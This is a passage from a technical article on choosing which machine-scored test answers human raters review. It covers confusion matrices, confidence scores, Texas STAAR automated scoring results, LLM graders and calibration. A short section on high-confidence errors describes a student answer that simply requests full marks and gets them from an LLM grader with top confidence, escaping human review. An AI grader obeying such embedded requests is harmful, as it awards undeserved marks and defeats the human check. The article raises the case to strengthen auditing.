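$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Texas uses patterns in the scoring models' outputs as the features, but a provider could add others, such as the length of an answer or the noise in a recording.

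A provider that scores with a language model can prompt it for its confidence in each score. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had models score a piece of student work and then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the score was correct. This works even when a company doesn't let customers see its model's internal probabilities. The provider can also score the same answer several times and count how often the model gives the same result, but this multiplies the cost.

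### A second scorer

A second machine provides information about individual records too, and the provider can combine its matrix with the first machine's. If the two machines' errors are independent among answers that deserve the same score, then

$$P(h \mid m_1, m_2) \propto P(h \mid m_1)\,P(m_2 \mid h).$$

The first factor comes from the first machine's row, and the second comes from the second machine's column probabilities. Dawid and Skene used this product for several doctors' opinions.

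Suppose both machines have the error pattern from the earlier 200-answer example, and the first gives an answer a 3. By itself, that score is right 80% of the time. The second machine's score changes this:

| Second machine's score | How often this happens | Chance that 3 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 61% | 94% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% |

When the second machine gives a 2, the first machine's 3 is slightly more likely to be right than it was before the second score, even though the machines disagree. The machines give a 2 to 18% of the answers that deserve a 3 but only 5% of those that deserve a 4, so a 2 makes the most common error, giving a 3 to an answer that deserves a 4, less likely. Sending every disagreement to raters would therefore use many reviews on answers with a below-average error rate. When the second machine gives a 4, the answer deserves a 4 about 62% of the time,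 so the provider could improve its scores by changing the 3 to a 4 without a review.

The independence assumption is a weak point because two machines that learned from the same human scores will tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula will then overstate how much their agreement proves. The provider can avoid the assumption by counting how often humans gave each score for every pair of machine scores. This takes many more old records, since a three-score scale then needs nine rows instead of three, and a six-score scale needs 36 instead of six.

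### The Texas reading tests

The largest published example of confidence-based review is Texas's state reading and writing test for grades 3 to 8 and two high-school English courses. In spring 2024, an automated engine scored 9,690,388 written answers to 24 questions, and human raters rescored about 28% of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the procedure and results. Cambium Assessment, the engine's supplier, did the analysis.

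Answers went to raters for one of three reasons:

| Reason | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Warning code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The human score replaced the engine's in all three groups, and raters did not see the engine's score. The engine flagged an answer as low-confidence if its confidence score fell in the lowest tenth for that question. The low-confidence share is well above 10% because Cambium retrained the engine during the test period, and an answer went to a rater if either the old or the new version flagged it. The engine automatically gave some answers a zero, such as those that were blank or mostly copied from the passage, and these never went to a rater.

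Sixteen of the questions asked for short answers worth one or two points. Averaged over these questions, the results were:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine agrees with the human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Two humans agree | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| QWK, machine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| QWK, two humans | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The confidence scores clearly separate easier answers from harder ones. We can estimate how many disagreements they found by applying each question's disagreement rate in the random sample to the rest of its answers. That gives about 727,000 disagreements on short answers outside the random sample. Raters reviewed the low-confidence answers, about 19% of the total, and found about 298,000 of them, or 41%. A uniform sample of the same size would have found about 19%. (Cambium had used 29% of the short answers in the random sample to retrain and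 test the engine, so the true number of disagreements may be somewhat higher.)

That leaves about 429,000 disagreements among the 4.6 million short answers that no human scored, about 9% of them. More disagreements therefore remained among the higher-confidence answers than raters found among the low-confidence ones.

Not all of these disagreements are mistakes by the machine. Two human raters disagreed on 21% of low-confidence answers, compared with 15% of answers in the random sample. Many of the low-confidence answers are probably close calls. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) notes that such answers are often on the border between two scores. Human review is most useful where people agree with each other much more than they agree with the machine.

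This varied greatly between questions. On a two-point grade 10 question, humans agreed with each other on 77% of the low-confidence answers but with the machine on only 60%. On a one-point grade 9 question, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. Raters scored 75,321 low-confidence answers to that second question, although a second human would have disagreed with them about as often as the machine did.

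### What a matrix could have added in Texas

Texas set a separate confidence threshold for each question, so raters received a similar share of the answers to every question, regardless of how accurately the engine scored it. The one-point questions required students to rewrite a sentence or two, and the engine rarely scored them wrong. The two-point questions tested reading comprehension and were much harder to score.

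Raters disagreed with the machine on about 15% of the low-confidence answers to one-point questions. On two-point questions, they disagreed on about 39% of the low-confidence answers, and the random sample implies a rate of about 17% for answers above the confidence threshold. Reviewing more of those above-threshold answers would therefore have found slightly more disagreements than reviewing the same number of low-confidence one-point answers. A separate agreement matrix for each question would have shown this difference.

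This argument needs some caution if the aim is to correct scores. Humans disagreed with each other on about 24% of the two-point answers in the random sample, more often than they disagreed with the machine, so many of the extra reviews would have replaced one defensible score with another.

The effects were larger for essays. The engine scored the ideas in each essay from 0 to 6 and matched the human score exactly on 54% of essays in the random sample and 38% of low-confidence essays. Confidence scores also helped to find large errors, since 18% of scores for low-confidence essays were off by two points or more, compared with 10% in the random sample.

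The warning codes were less useful. About 65,000 answers got a code because they contained many words the engine had not seen in training. Expert raters scored all of them and gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers to each question. An answer can be very unusual and still easy to score. The agency suggested it might stop sending these answers to people.

### Later evidence from Texas

The web page for the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* lists no study devoted to automated scoring after spring 2024. Most of the later evidence comes from appeals, in which a school district or parent pays $50 for a human to rescore a test and gets the money back if the score changes.

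The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the district appealed 5,420 tests and 35% of the scores went up. Across the state, districts had appealed about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 of those scores (28%) had changed.

These figures don't show how often the engine was wrong. Districts chose tests whose scores they thought had a good chance of rising, and a rescore could not lower a score. Humans had originally scored some of the appealed answers. The state runs the rescoring, so it isn't an independent check.

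The third-grade results are hard to explain by selection alone. Scores rose on about 70% of the appealed third-grade tests in the state, and on 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Districts also chose which tests to appeal in the other grades, but far fewer of those scores changed. The published figures don't show whether the engine, the raters or the choice of tests was responsible.

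A later state review raised the scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, but according to The Texas Tribune, the engine had not scored any of the answers involved. Those answers were short text entries, such as a number or a single word.

Texas has since added a rule for cases where a correction could change a student's performance level: from December 2025, raters automatically rescore the student's essay if the total score is within one point of the next level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law doesn't require this until the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). Like targeted double scoring, the rule doesn't account for how likely the score is to be wrong, so it works best alongside a measure of that likelihood.

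Saving money is one reason not to send most answers to raters. The state agency told The Austin Chronicle that it hired almost 10,000 fewer graders in 2024 than the roughly 15,000 it hired in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

### Language models as graders

Studies from 2026 have tested similar methods on language models that grade short answers. Raikote and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on past answers, sent its low-confidence grades to a teacher, and used the teacher's corrections to train it further. They simulated the teacher with grades already in their datasets. After one round of corrections on the data-mining exams, the system accepted its own grades for 35% of 131 test answers. QWK was 0.88 for the accepted answers and 0.54 for the rest.

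The confidence scores separated good grades from bad ones, but the accepted group contained only about 46 answers, and a teacher would have had to grade almost two thirds of the set. The highest QWK in the paper's results for the primary-school science answers is 0.76, although the abstract reports expert-level quality (a QWK of at least 0.80) on 35% to 65% of answers in all three datasets. On the engineering answers, QWK was 0.84 when the system accepted 45% of its grades and 0.67 when it accepted 90%.

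The same group then built a version for teachers, which Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027) describe in *CHiLLER*. They replayed a 2025 exam with 976 answers and tested the system on 180 of them. It sent every answer with a confidence below 0.50 to the teacher:

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | All errors found | Large errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 12 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
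| 0.50 | 29 | 19 of 46 | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 29 of 46 | 11 of 12 |

A large error is a score that is off by two marks or more. At the 0.50 threshold, the teacher would review 16% of the answers and find 41% of all errors and 75% of the large ones. The test had only 12 large errors, so the true share of large errors found could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

The saving in work was also much smaller than the 16% review rate suggests. The system used 657 human-graded answers from the same exam for training and another 139 to set its temperature. Together with the 29 reviews, people graded 825 of the 976 answers, or 85%. In a much larger exam, the answers graded for setup would be a smaller share of the total, and a smaller training batch might work almost as well, but the study doesn't test either.

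How confidence is measured affects how well it identifies scoring errors. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, an open model marked about 4,500 science answers as correct or incorrect and was right on 70%. Its internal probabilities were the least reliable way to tell which marks were wrong. Its stated confidence and the agreement between repeated runs worked better, and combining all three worked best.

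The best version also grouped past answers by meaning and measured how mixed the human marks were in each group. If people had marked some answers in a group correct and others incorrect, a new answer similar to them was probably hard to mark. Like the agreement matrix, this method uses past human scores to judge a new record, but it groups records by meaning instead of by machine score.

With this combined measure, setting aside the least certain 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest from 70% to about 90%. That 40% must have contained about 80% of the errors, so raters reviewing it would find errors in roughly 59% of the answers, twice the rate for uniform auditing. The gain is similar to the 2.2 times in Texas and the 2.6 times in the data-mining exam. None of these studies compares its confidence scores with class precision alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain could have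 come from a confusion matrix.

### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A provider can send low-confidence records to another model instead of to people. Burleigh tested systems in which a small model scores every record and a larger, more expensive one rescores the doubtful ones. The data were 2,100 yes-or-no judgements about whether students had shown an understanding of a mathematical idea in a conversation with a chatbot. Three experts had judged each case, and Burleigh treated the majority view as correct.

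He measured the quality of the stated confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.76 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini model used only three values in all 2,100 judgements, almost all of them close to 100. No threshold can separate records with the same confidence, so the Gemini model's confidence has the same limitation as a matrix with three rows.

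With Claude, sending 7% of cases to the larger model raised kappa (agreement corrected for chance) from 0.783 to 0.802. The larger model alone scored 0.819 and cost about four times as much as the combined system. GPT-5.4 nano's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy justified, and the best threshold sent 47% of its cases to the larger model.

The larger models weren't a full substitute for people. On the 139 cases that Claude Haiku passed to the larger model, Haiku's kappa was 0.21 and the larger model's was 0.47, far below the 0.71 or more that human raters reached on every criterion. Some of these cases had no clear answer. All three small models stated lower confidence when the experts had disagreed, and on those cases their confidence was a much weaker indicator of whether they matched the majority. For Claude Haiku, the quality measure fell from 0.88 on unanimous cases to 0.62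 on split ones.

### High confidence in wrong scores

Human raters who check only records below a confidence threshold miss every error above it, so the worst failures are wrong scores with high confidence. For example, Raikote and colleagues tested their grader with an answer that asked for full marks. A version that they had not adapted enough to the exam gave it full marks with the highest possible confidence. A student who knew this could use such a request to get undeserved marks and avoid a human check.

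The same trick would work less well under the matrix method, because the answer would get the same weight as every other answer with full marks. That weight may be small, but the student can't reduce it further by what they write. Reviewing a uniform random sample protects more generally, because what an answer says doesn't affect its chance of being selected.

Confidence scores can also be inaccurate when nobody is trying to cheat. When Raikote and colleagues set the temperature using earlier years of the same course, the grader's confidence scores were too high on the new exam. A fixed threshold of 0.50 would then send too few answers to the teacher. Confidence scores can become outdated, like a confusion matrix, and the provider needs recent human scores to notice.

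### Fixing the tolerated error instead of the budget

So far, the provider has had a fixed number of reviews and has tried to find as many errors as possible. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) instead have the provider choose the share of wrong scores it can tolerate, $\varepsilon$, and the highest acceptable risk of exceeding that share, $\alpha$. The method then determines how many records people have to review.

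Let $U_i$ be the uncertainty of record $i$, for example 1 minus its confidence score. If raters review every record with an uncertainty above some threshold $u$, and their scores are right, the share of errors left in the whole set is

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}\,\mathbf{1}\{m_i \ne h_i\}.$$

The provider doesn't know $L(u)$, so it first has raters score a random sample and uses their scores to calculate an upper limit for $L(u)$ at each threshold. It then chooses the highest threshold at which this limit is at most $\varepsilon$, and raters score every record above it. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the final set contains at most the tolerated share of errors.

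The final error rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit even if the confidence scores are poor, but raters will then have to review more records because errors will be spread over all levels of uncertainty. The guarantee requires a safety margin. With a random sample of 300 records, a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 5% risk, the estimated error rate would have to be about 7.5% or lower.

Matrix weights fit this method poorly because all records with the same machine score have the same uncertainty. The threshold can fall only between scores. In the earlier example with 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs, there are only four possibilities:

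| Raters review | Reviews | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24% |
| All Cs | 200 | 14% |
| All Bs and Cs | 500 | 5% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0% |

A provider that tolerates a 10% error rate has to review 500 records and ends up with 5%, ignoring the safety margin and the random sample. If it broke ties at random, it could review all the Cs and about 133 of the Bs, or 333 records in total. If confidence scores split the Bs into 150 that are right 90% of the time and 150 that are right 50% of the time, raters could check Bs only from the less accurate half, which would reduce the total to about 280.

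### When the matrix is the better tool

Some scoring engines return only a score. A provider that buys such a service can still build a confusion matrix by comparing the engine's scores with human ones. It could also train its own model to predict errors from the answers, but that takes more human scores and more expertise. Even published interfaces to language models can omit token probabilities. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's doesn't provide them at all, and OpenAI's doesn't provide them for its reasoning models.

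The matrix is also safer when confidence scores exist but nobody has checked them against human scores on similar records. A class precision is calculated from counts, and the provider can see how many records were used. A language model's confidence score of 0.95 looks like a probability even if the model gives nearly every answer the same score.

Confidence scores that are informative within each machine score can still mislead when the provider compares records with different scores. Suppose a machine gives 100 records an A, with a class precision of 0.9, and another 100 a C, with a class precision of 0.5. In each group, it gives half of the records a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.75. The true chances that the scores are right are:

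| Machine score | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Raters can review 50 records. Uniform auditing finds 15 errors on average. Choosing at random among the 100 records with a confidence of 0.75 finds only 22, because half of the reviews go to As that are mostly right. Choosing at random among the Cs, based on the matrix, finds 25. The confidence scores are useful, but by themselves they find fewer errors than the matrix does.

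### Calibrating confidence within each score

The provider can do better by using both the matrix and the confidence. In the example, the 50 Cs with a confidence of 0.75 contain 35 errors, 10 more than the provider would find in 50 reviews chosen with the matrix alone. To identify such records, the provider has to turn each combination of machine score and confidence into a realistic probability of error.

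With many old records, it could divide each row of the matrix into bands of confidence and count how often the machine was right in each. With fewer, it can fit a logistic regression that has a separate constant for each machine score:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = a_m + b\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the reported confidence, $a_m$ adjusts for the machine score, and $b$ measures how much information the confidence adds to that score. On a six-score scale, we estimate seven numbers, compared with six for the class precisions alone.

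If the confidence is uninformative, $b$ will be close to 0, and every record will get roughly the class precision of its machine score, as in the matrix method. If the confidence is already accurate, $b$ will be close to 1 and all the constants close to 0, so the formula will leave it almost unchanged. In intermediate cases, the fitted probabilities for each machine score still average to its class precision in the old records.

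The provider can put the resulting probability into the original weight, $-\log p$, or review the records with the lowest probabilities first. To estimate accuracy, it should save each record's inclusion probability, because records with the same machine score no longer have the same chance of review. As with the matrix, the old records must be ones that neither the scoring model nor the confidence model was trained on.

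Using a single $b$ means assuming that confidence is equally informative for every score. If the machine's confidence is useful for middle scores but meaningless for the highest one, the formula will misrank records with the highest score. Using a separate $b$ for each score fixes this, but a row with only 20 old records has too few to estimate $b$ reliably. For such rows, the class precision with the add-one adjustment is safer.
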